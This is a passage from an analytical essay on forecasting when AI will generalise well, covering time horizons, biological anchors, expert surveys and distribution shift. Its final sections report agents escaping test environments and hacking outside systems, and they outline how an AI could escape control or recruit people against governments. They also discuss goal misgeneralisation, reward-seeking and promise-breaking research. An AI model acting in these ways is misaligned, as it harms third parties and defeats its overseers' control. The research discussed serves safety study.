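Kwa and colleagues tested how much tidiness matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is the best evidence that the trend applies beyond tidy tasks, though even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

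Tasks that require judgement are harder to plot on the trend line. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's coding agents perform in its own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. Their success rate is 79% on checking training runs but only 25% on complex programming of inference software, which runs finished models.

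Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures discredit the famous trend lines. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. His numbers imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

Part of this gap may arise because the estimates measure different people's time. If insiders work 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors, a 27-hour task on METR's scale would take an insider between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. OpenAI's agents complete about half of the tasks the company estimates at two to four hours, which fits this range well if those estimates refer to its own researchers.

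Naam also responds to the objection that some real tasks are impossible. Suppose 15% of them are, perhaps because the agent lacks access to something it needs. On METR's curve, this shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.5 but the 80% horizon by a factor of 5, because the agent has to complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% overall. Together, the two effects could explain a ratio of 33. They would not explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the September 2027 date will apply only to benchmark tasks, and it will be much longer before AI can do a month of ordinary research work.

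### Biological anchors

Before METR had a trend to extend, the most influential forecasts estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need and when someone could afford it. The best known is Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which she published while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra estimated how much computing such a system might need using "biological anchors", which are quantities from nature such as the computing done by a human brain or by the whole of evolution.

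In the versions based on neural networks, the computing needed for training is

C = F × H × n.

F is the computing needed to run the model for one second of experience, which Cotra based on estimates for the brain. The number of training examples, n, grows with the size of the network. H is the horizon length, which is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. (METR's horizon is different, because it describes the tasks that a trained model can do.)

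H, the wait for feedback, is about a second for a model that predicts the next word. For a model that learned to run a business and waited a month for each result, H would be about 2.6 million seconds. Cotra considered three ranges for H: seconds to minutes, hours to days, and months to years. Each range is about a thousand times longer than the one before, so moving up one range multiplies the computation needed for training by about a thousand.

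The choice of H in Cotra's model is an assumption about generalisation. A short horizon assumes that an AI system trained mostly on short tasks will also cope with long ones, while a long horizon assumes that it will have to practise long tasks from beginning to end many times. Cotra's model doesn't predict which assumption is right. She gave the short, medium and long ranges probabilities of 20%, 30% and 15%, and divided the rest among other possibilities.

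Choosing the long range for H instead of the short one delays the forecast by about 15 to 25 years. Each step up in H is a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computing needed about every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years until it reached a limit. Together these give about 1.3 doublings a year, so each step delays the forecast by roughly 8 years, or 12 if spending has stopped growing.

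Her overall median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to find short training horizons more plausible. She had previously thought transformative AI would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which might require long training tasks. She now thought AI might transform the world without that ability, for instance by automating AI research. This reason for an earlier forecast did not make a solution to the generalisation problem any more likely.

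Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that the brain's computing is a poor guide to how much a machine would need, because the two use it so differently. Cotra's inputs also grew faster than she had assumed. Epoch AI later estimated that algorithmic progress halved the computing needed for language models about every eight months, and that the computing used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. Together, those rates amount to a 1,000-fold increase in effective computing in less than three years. A wrong assumption about H then matters much less, as long as companies can sustain that growth.

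METR's results suggest that in software, training on short tasks prepares models for long ones. Models train on single tokens and on tasks that rarely take months, yet they now complete many tasks that take people more than a day. This supports a short H for work with checkable answers, but there is much less evidence for work whose results take months to arrive.

### Predicting accuracy under distribution shift

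*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) measured the generalisation gap directly, which time horizons and biological anchors don't do. It tested many image classifiers on data similar to their training data and on data that had shifted away from it, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. For many of these shifts, a forecaster could predict a classifier's accuracy on one kind of data from its accuracy on the other.

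The relation is a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. If Φ⁻¹ stands for this conversion, the relation is

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b.

Suppose one model scores 80% on familiar data and 60% on shifted data, and a better one scores 90% and 72%. The transformed scores are 0.84 and 0.25 for the first model and 1.28 and 0.58 for the second. A line through the two points has a slope a of about 0.75 and an intercept b of about −0.38. A third model that scores 98% on familiar data has a transformed score of 2.05, so the line predicts

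0.75 × 2.05 − 0.38 ≈ 1.16,

which converts back to about 88% on shifted data. Extending a line through the original percentages would have given about 82%.

On the same line, a model would need about 99.94% accuracy on the familiar data, or roughly one error in 1,700, to score 98% on the shifted data. The gap would fall below two percentage points only at about that level. A forecaster who also had a trend for accuracy on familiar data could estimate when models would reach it.

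But Miller and colleagues found that the linear relation was weaker for some artificial changes to images, such as added noise, and for pictures of tissue from different hospitals. A classifier that relies on a misleading clue can even do worse on shifted data as it improves on familiar data, as happened with the coloured digits.

A new kind of model may also lie far from the line. In 2021 Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their captions on the internet. It scored 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, without training on ImageNet's own examples. An older network that had trained on them scored the same. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the older network scored 25% and CLIP scored 60%. A line through the older models would have predicted nothing like this. (The internet contains many sketches, so the shift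 was probably smaller for CLIP than for the older network.)

The line also requires correct answers for some of the shifted data, but a hospital that buys a model may have thousands of new scans and no correct answers for them. In 2022, Garg and colleagues proposed using the model's confidence to estimate its accuracy instead. If the model is 90% accurate on familiar cases, they find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If only 70% of the new cases exceed that level, they predict 70% accuracy. They also showed that no such method can work for every shift, because each one relies on some assumption about how the new cases differ from the old.

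*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared the main methods of this kind on a shared collection of trained models and shifted datasets. The methods gave useful predictions for artificial changes such as blur and noise but were much less reliable for natural shifts, which matter most for deployment. These predictions were only about how existing models would do on data researchers already had, and it is even harder to predict how future models will handle future shifts.

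### The cost of resisting adversarial images

Researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power it would take to achieve one narrow kind of robustness, resistance to adversarial images. These are pictures changed very slightly to fool a classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues studied them in 2024 using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. The best classifiers were almost 100% accurate on ordinary pictures but only about 71% on adversarial ones.

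The standard defence is to include adversarial images in the training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks this way and fitted scaling laws, formulas that relate accuracy to the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. They used the formulas to find a more efficient training recipe, which reached 74% accuracy. The formulas also predicted that accuracy would rise slowly and level off at about 90%. A small test suggested that people would do about as well, because some of the altered images no longer match their labels.

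Reaching the human level this way would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so the classifier would need about 50,000 times as much computing to recognise pictures 32 pixels wide. If the largest training runs kept growing by a factor of 4.5 a year, a run of that size would become possible about seven years after GPT-4, or around 2030. But no company is likely to use its largest training run for this, so the classifier may not be built until long after that.

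Progress with similar methods has been slow, as the formulas predicted. Later in 2024, Amini and colleagues raised accuracy to about 75% by adjusting the networks' internal signals. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a very different defence that combined views of a picture at several resolutions. It seemed to do well without adversarial training, until a team including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr designed attacks that cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. A forecaster who had treated the new defence as a break in the trend would have had to reverse that judgement within months.

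In 2025 researchers at OpenAI found that several kinds of attack on the company's reasoning models succeeded less often when the models used more computing power to reason before answering, though some attacks still worked. The models had not been specially trained to resist the attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues' formulas don't include computing power used at this stage, so their estimate applies to one method of defence and may be far too high for another.

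### Sudden jumps and missing methods

A score that runs from 0% to 100% can stay near zero for a long time and then rise very quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, the best standard-harness score rose by about 7 percentage points between March and July 2026 and then by 55 in eight weeks, although the two increases are about equal in log-odds. If a model's log-odds of success rise by one unit a month, its score will take about 2.4 months to go from 1% to 10% and about another 4.4 months to reach 90%. A forecaster who extended the early percentages in a straight line would expect the second stage to take about 21 months. METR's time horizon is better to extrapolate because it has no upper limit, but a forecaster still has to decide what length of task would count as solving the generalisation problem.

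A trend also reflects only the kinds of improvement that happened while it was being measured. METR's line was steady partly because many separate advances contributed to it. If researchers find useful ideas at random times, averaging ten a year, a forecaster can expect about 20 in two years, give or take four or five, and overall progress will look smooth. But if human-like learning depends on one idea that takes ten years to find on average, there is an 18% chance that someone will find it in the next two years, and the line will look the same until they do.

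## Forecasting by asking people, and how the answers turned out

Forecasters also ask AI researchers, or people with a good record of predicting other things, when they expect particular advances. People can at least guess at ideas that nobody has had yet, which a trend line can't account for. Some of their answers can now be checked, because researchers have been collecting them since before the current kind of language model existed.

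### How answers become a probability by date

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a mid-2016 survey in which 352 of the 1,634 machine-learning researchers contacted (21%) replied. The largest survey, in October 2023, received 2,778 replies, or 15% of the people it reached (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Industry researchers were only 61% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, so the 2023 survey probably under-represents the people building the largest models.

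Each respondent gives three points for a milestone, such as the years by which they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of it. A smooth curve through the points supplies that person's probability for every other year. The survey then averages the curves of all n respondents:

P(by year t) = [P₁(by year t) + P₂(by year t) + … + Pₙ(by year t)] / n.

If one researcher puts the chance of reaching the milestone by 2040 at 90% and another puts it at 20%, the pooled chance is 55%. The headline date is the year the pooled chance reaches 50%. Here that would be shortly before 2040, although one researcher expects the milestone much sooner and the other much later.

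Survey respondents receive the same payment whatever they answer. Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy instead, usually with a rule that makes honesty the best strategy. One such rule is the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

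On the prediction platform Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. This keeps the estimate up to date. But forecasters on a question about the 2030s won't learn their scores for years, so the incentive to be accurate is weak.

### Learning a new game and recognising a new object

Several of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey require a system to learn something new from little experience, though no question in the survey mentioned generalisation by name. Each date below is mid-2016 plus the survey's median forecast in years.

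| Milestone | Respondents | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Beat human novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 33 | early 2023 |
| Recognise a new object in real scenes after seeing one labelled picture | 32 | late 2025 |
| Play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a novice after under 10 minutes | 44 | late 2028 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world by spending time in it | 52 | early 2031 |
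| Beat the best Go players after practising on no more games than they have | 42 | early 2034 |

The Atari forecast was too early. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, a Rethink Priorities researcher checked all 32 milestones and judged that no system had reached the Atari one by February 2023. EfficientZero, the game-playing program that Patel cites as a fast learner, gets two hours of play per game, six times the 20 minutes the milestone allows. A current language model might do well in 20 minutes, but its training data probably includes guides to most Atari games, and the milestone rules out knowledge of specific games.

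It is hard to say whether any system has met the one-picture milestone. A current model can take a photograph in its prompt and look for the same object in other photographs. But the milestone requires the object to be new to the system, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen almost anything a tester would choose, including the survey's own example, a platypus.

The closest result to the random computer game milestone is GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, which came about two years before the median forecast. However, ARC-AGI-3's games are small and turn-based, whereas the milestone covers any computer game, including difficult ones that need fast reactions. On a strict reading, no system has met it yet.

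The 2023 survey asked about the same milestones. By then ChatGPT had appeared, and respondents had become much more optimistic about AI in general. Among those who gave years for fixed probabilities, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task was more than 12 years earlier than in 2022. The dates for the first three milestones in the table were only one to two and a half years earlier, and the date for the virtual-world milestone was three and a half years later. Any of these smaller shifts could be due to chance. So respondents seem to have treated ChatGPT as a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but not as much of a reason to expect faster learning.

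### Accurate on the total, decades out on mathematics

Rethink Priorities counted 10 of the 32 AI milestones as reached by February 2023, while the experts' answers implied about nine. The experts' Brier score was 0.21. Assigning 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, and multiplying or dividing all the experts' waiting times by 1.5 would have scored worse still. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on the same survey in the magazine Asterisk, judged the experts' overall view of progress to be "just right".

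The total was good, but it combined errors in opposite directions. AI had progressed faster than the experts expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at playing games and controlling robots. The experts gave AI a 50% chance of being able to fold laundry by early 2022, and Erdil still lists it as a prediction for 2027.

Some of the judgements are also doubtful. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading company could do it within a year of choosing to, which nobody can observe directly. The experts thought the video game Angry Birds would be easy, and the post counts that forecast as a miss, but AI probably hadn't met the milestone because no leading company had seriously tried. The author changed two verdicts after readers objected. One reader pointed out that respondents to the 2022 survey placed some milestones about five years away, but ChatGPT reached them a few months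 later. They also predicted a future date for at least one milestone that AI had already reached. This reader suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky.

The errors in mathematics became much larger after that check. In 2016 the experts' median forecast was that machines would take 33.8 years, until about 2050, to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human entrant had scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so this was not quite the same as entering the contest, but the forecast was still about 24 years too late.

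The 2023 survey was no more accurate. Its median forecast for solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years, longer than for any other task on its list. OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, three years after the survey.

### How the wording changes the date

In 2023 AI Impacts asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked another group the same about every occupation. The pooled answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first, if it is later at all.

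Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the 69-year gap. Respondents who were asked about occupations had first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and picturing a real job may make automation seem harder. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level performance on all tasks. The other half gave the chance of it within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both are ways of asking for the same curve, but the first gave a forecast of 2040, 17 years away, and the second gave 2057, 34 years away. AI Impacts doesn't know which is more accurate, so it weights them equally, and the headline date of 2047 depends partly on that choice.

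The headline date for human-level AI hardly moved between the 2016 survey, which gave 2061, and the 2022 survey, which gave 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey of 296 researchers conducted in 2019, also gave 2060. In little more than a year after the 2022 survey, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Forecasts also varied with respondents' backgrounds. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

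The two ways of asking for a date produced answers that were further apart than the ends of Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years. Surveys of this kind can show that researchers' expectations have changed, but the results are too sensitive to wording to help anyone choose between a forecast of three years and one of fifteen.

### Steinhardt's tournament

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. He recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, with $5,000 in prizes for each test. They entered probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their confidence as well as their central guesses. He described the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

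| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems with written answers) | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes to the images | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

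The forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics and knowledge and overestimated progress in robustness to altered images. Their largest error by far was in mathematics. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and AI gained about seven and a half times as many points as they expected.

That error depended on a coincidence. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% on the day the question closed, when the previous best score was about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the same forecast would have been too high by nearly six points. The forecasters were wrong about how far models would get in mathematics over the following years, but they missed a sudden jump rather than the steady climb the table suggests.

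More skilled forecasters would not have done much better. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, who now works on the *AI 2027* forecasts, also entered a prediction and later called it "quite poor". Hypermind's software limited the width of some distributions, which may explain part of the error on MMLU, but Lifland thought a wider range would very probably not have made his mathematics forecast a good one.

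Forecasts of mathematics performance were much more accurate in the second year. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the best MATH score reached 69.6% by June 2023, within Hypermind's range and slightly below the middle of Steinhardt's forecast. The MMLU result was somewhat above the middle of his forecast and again far outside Hypermind's range.

The second post also compares AI experts with superforecasters, people whose past predictions on many subjects have been unusually accurate. In a 2022 tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, both groups forecast MATH scores for 2024. The superforecasters' first answers gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55%, and AI passed that level a year early. Some of them may not have heard about Minerva when they answered. The experts were more optimistic and seemed more accurate. Steinhardt had suspected that AI researchers would do worse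 than professional forecasters. He now thinks researchers can forecast well if they have some practice and a reason to try, unlike when they give casual opinions.

By 2025 the typical forecast of AI performance in mathematics was almost exact, and the large errors were now in other subjects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions for that year with the results. The median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Forecasts were too low for simple computer use (60% against 72.6%) and 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

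### What experts and forecasters expect now

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a series of monthly surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and people from industry. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts about AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a system on sale that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by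 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The year 2050 is easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chance by 2039 is 0.8 × 25%, or 20%. The chance reaches 50% when the conditional figure reaches 62.5%, which is about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. (This treats the median answers as if they came from one person, so it is only approximate.)

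The question also asks what the panel will *agree* on, because otherwise nobody could say when AGI had arrived. This wording can cause confusion. If everyone expects 40% of the panel to call the systems of 2040 AGI, the chance that a majority will do so may still be close to zero. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its launch report after a reader found a similar error in how it described one question.

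The panel's experts expected the longest software task that a model could complete 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, already close to the year-end forecast. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. METR's November results imply about 5.4 hours at 80% success. At the current pace, that figure will pass eight hours in early 2027, although METR's newer set of tasks may not be comparable with the one the experts had in mind.

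The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a question much closer to the dispute over new learning methods. In its survey for a 2025 report, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had 475 participants, 67% of them academics, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The 76% may be based on fewer people. Most of the percentages that AAAI (2025) gives for its ethics questions, such as 49.38% and 71.88%, are consistent with 160 answers, which suggests that participants answered questions on only some of the topics.

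This result supports Sutskever's diagnosis more than his dates, because the AAAI question did not ask when AGI would come. A respondent who expects AI to invent a better learning method in 2028 could still think that scaling current approaches is unlikely to succeed. The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed since the survey, which took place when reasoning models were new. Some respondents may have been thinking mainly of larger models trained on more text.

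Metaculus gives earlier dates for AGI than the expert panel does. Its main question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), had a median of April 2030 in early 2025 and June 2033 that October. The median moved about three years later in the same year that models reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. A page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows a median of September 2032, with about 1,800 forecasters, and a later copy shows August 2032.

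To count, a single system has to meet four conditions:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which human judges who are trying to expose it can send text, images and audio,
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using robotic hardware,
- average at least 90% on MMLU, with no subject below 75%,
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

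Current models would probably pass the last two, so the timing now depends mostly on robotics and long conversations with suspicious judges. None of the four criteria measures how much experience the system needed. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises this objection, noting that a rigid model that could not develop new abilities might still qualify. Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%, but only seven people had traded.

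A few Metaculus questions come closer to generalisation. The site's question about "weakly general" AI, which Anthony (2020) opened, requires a system to learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. This limits the system's experience, but the limit is 300 times the 20 minutes allowed in the AI Impacts milestone. Another question was about the highest score on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027. In spring 2026 the estimate from 724 forecasters was 91.4%, and GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% by November. Neither these questions nor the AI Impacts milestones cover when a system will keep learning on the job without losing older skills.

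### How far the record can correct a forecast

The record is too small and too mixed to show that forecasters always underestimate AI, though many people conclude this from results like Minerva's and think every date should move closer. In the first year of Steinhardt's tournament, three of the four results were higher than forecast. If errors were equally likely in either direction, at least three of the four would be high 31% of the time. Moving the 2016 forecasts for laundry or Atari games closer would have made them less accurate.

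The evidence that forecasters were overconfident is stronger. Two of the four results, MATH and MMLU, fell outside ranges that should have contained them 90% of the time. If the ranges were well judged and the four questions independent, two or more misses would happen only about 5% of the time. The true figure is higher because the same advances in language models drove both scores. Even so, the safer correction is to widen the range of dates in both directions. For a forecast centred on 2035, this raises both the chance of a solution before 2030 and the chance of one after 2045.

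The contrast between capability and robustness depends on even fewer cases. The tournament had only one robustness test, and its result was less than four points below the forecast. By 2024 the best classifiers had reached about 71% on this kind of test, so AI reached the forecast level within about two years of the deadline. One of the 2016 milestones is evidence against the contrast, because it required robustness to a shift in the sound and may have been reached early. The experts gave a 50% chance that by early 2024 AI would transcribe speech with varied accents in noisy places as well as a typical person. According to the Rethink Priorities post, OpenAI's Whisper model had done this by February 2023, although a reader who tried a noisy recording thought a typical person would have done better.

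## When dangers from autonomous agents become relevant

Advanced agentic risk is the risk that an AI agent that plans and acts on its own over long periods could do serious harm by pursuing aims people did not want. If this risk arises only once the generalisation problem is solved, someone who expects a solution in 2040 can expect to have a lot of time to prepare. The date of the solution matters much less if agents can become dangerous while they still learn poorly. Which of these is true depends on what skills an agent needs to do serious harm, and on whether its aims become safer as its skills improve.

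### Why the danger might wait

An agent that tried to escape human control would have to do many things nobody had trained it to do. It might need to copy itself to computers its developers don't run, find money to pay for them, and hide from people looking for it. It could not practise by making thousands of attempts from the same starting point, which is how reinforcement learning usually produces skill. Its opponents would also react, which could ruin its plans.

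Long plans are fragile unless the agent can recover from mistakes. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the plan. The chance of success is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the agent can repair nine mistakes out of ten, only 0.5% of steps end in an unrepaired mistake, and the chance of success rises to about 61%. Repairing mistakes depends heavily on generalisation, because a mistake often puts the agent in a situation unlike anything in its training.

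Patel blames models' limited usefulness at work on their poor learning abilities, which should also make them worse at long, secret projects. Erdil, who doubts that AI research will keep speeding itself up for very long, told Patel that it is too early for AI companies to pause development.

The calculation above assumes a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and 300 copies of an agent try independently, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Real copies would be far from independent, since a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same tasks, and a failed attempt could alert people. But an agent that can fail unnoticed and try again needs a much lower success rate per attempt than one that gets a single chance.

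### Which skills could be enough

An agent skilled in only one field can still do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an agent that used several of its models, and had relaxed some of the models' usual restrictions. The agent left a supposedly isolated test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Brinsa, 2026, *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*).

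Cotra and two co-authors wrote up an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Patel's *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), an interview about the findings, is subtitled "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." The case they investigated was not the only one of its kind. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

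These incidents are good evidence that an agent can do damage without learning the way people do. Hacking suits reinforcement learning because a program can check whether a break-in worked and the agent can practise on copies of the target. The incidents are much weaker evidence that an agent could take over a country, because breaking into a company's computers is a far smaller task than keeping control of them while governments try to take them back.

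Skill in AI research could be dangerous indirectly, because an AI that was poor at most jobs might still build a successor that was competent at them.

An agent could also get people to supply the skills it lacks. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, said in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that a system trying to undermine human control could recruit human allies or set people with conflicting goals against one another (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government tried to shut AI down, the system could spread confusion about what was happening. Ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI itself was responsible, or a government or technology company was abusing it.

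Language models have trained on a great deal of persuasive writing, so persuading one person is a fairly familiar task for them. Keeping thousands of people working together against a government that is fighting back is much less familiar, and Reed would expect training in a data centre to prepare a model poorly for it. Partial generalisation is therefore probably enough for hacking and fraud, but less clearly enough for a takeover, unless the agent can learn the missing skills quickly or find people who have them.

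### The agent that ran past the coin

The danger also depends on what an agent is trying to do. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation (skilful pursuit of an unintended aim) in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The agent received a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. A program generated the levels, so the agent had to learn to handle obstacles in general rather than memorise a route.

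The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward, much as "find the cow" and "find the grass" gave nearly the same answers in the earlier example. Both aims have the same error under the training distribution P, so training does not favour either one. Their errors differ only under the new distribution Q.

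A faster learner would not necessarily have done better, because it might have reached the wrong place sooner. Obstacles stop a clumsy agent whatever its goal, so the game gives feedback on skill even in new levels, but it gives none on the goal once the rewards stop. The agent missed the coin less often when Langosco and colleagues changed the training by putting the coin in random places in some of the levels.

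In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how such aims form. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of the agents on a second object. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

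Training did not specify how the agents should choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object for each agent, and in about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. In agents trained twice, preferences from the first stage persisted, even for features that the second object lacked.

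This matters for language models because companies also train them in stages, some of which are meant to shape the model's values. An aim from an early stage might survive later training that doesn't reward it. The experiments used small networks in toy mazes, so they show only that this can happen. Encouragingly, a formula with only a few adjustable numbers predicted much of the agents' behaviour from their training history, so developers may eventually be able to forecast a system's aims as well as its skills.

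### Could better generalisers understand people better?

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model has a way of representing what its designers want, because it has trained on an enormous amount of writing about people's wishes and intentions. If someone asks it to cut a company's costs, it should be able to work out that this doesn't mean cancelling the fire insurance, even if its training contained no example of that mistake. Misreading an instruction is a failure to generalise, so a system that generalises better should misread instructions less often.

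Some experiments support this optimistic view. Researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations to train models in traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and the models also improved on a range of other safety tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. The model improved in fields left out of its training, and instructions to play a harmful character became less effective at corrupting it. The results were much weaker in other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data were not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

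According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how well future AIs will treat people and about how relevant it is that current ones mostly seem nice.

But a model can understand what people want without doing it, just as a fraudster may understand a victim very well and still cheat them. A model that is better at working out what its developers want will also be better at predicting what its grader, the program that scores its answers in training, will reward. When the two differ, training reinforces what the grader rewards.

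### Models that try to please the grader

A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it works out what its grader will reward and acts accordingly. This differs from reward hacking, which is cheating to get a high score. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of a model that notices it could cheat on a programming test, decides that a grader would probably catch it, and solves the problem properly. The model is reward-seeking but has not hacked anything, and it loses its reason for behaving well if it concludes that nobody is checking.

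Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that pleases the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

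Researchers generated thousands of fake news articles, memos and manuals, and trained two copies of a model on different sets of them. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one kind of behaviour and the company's leaders preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy behaves as the grader in its documents prefers, the model is reward-seeking.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

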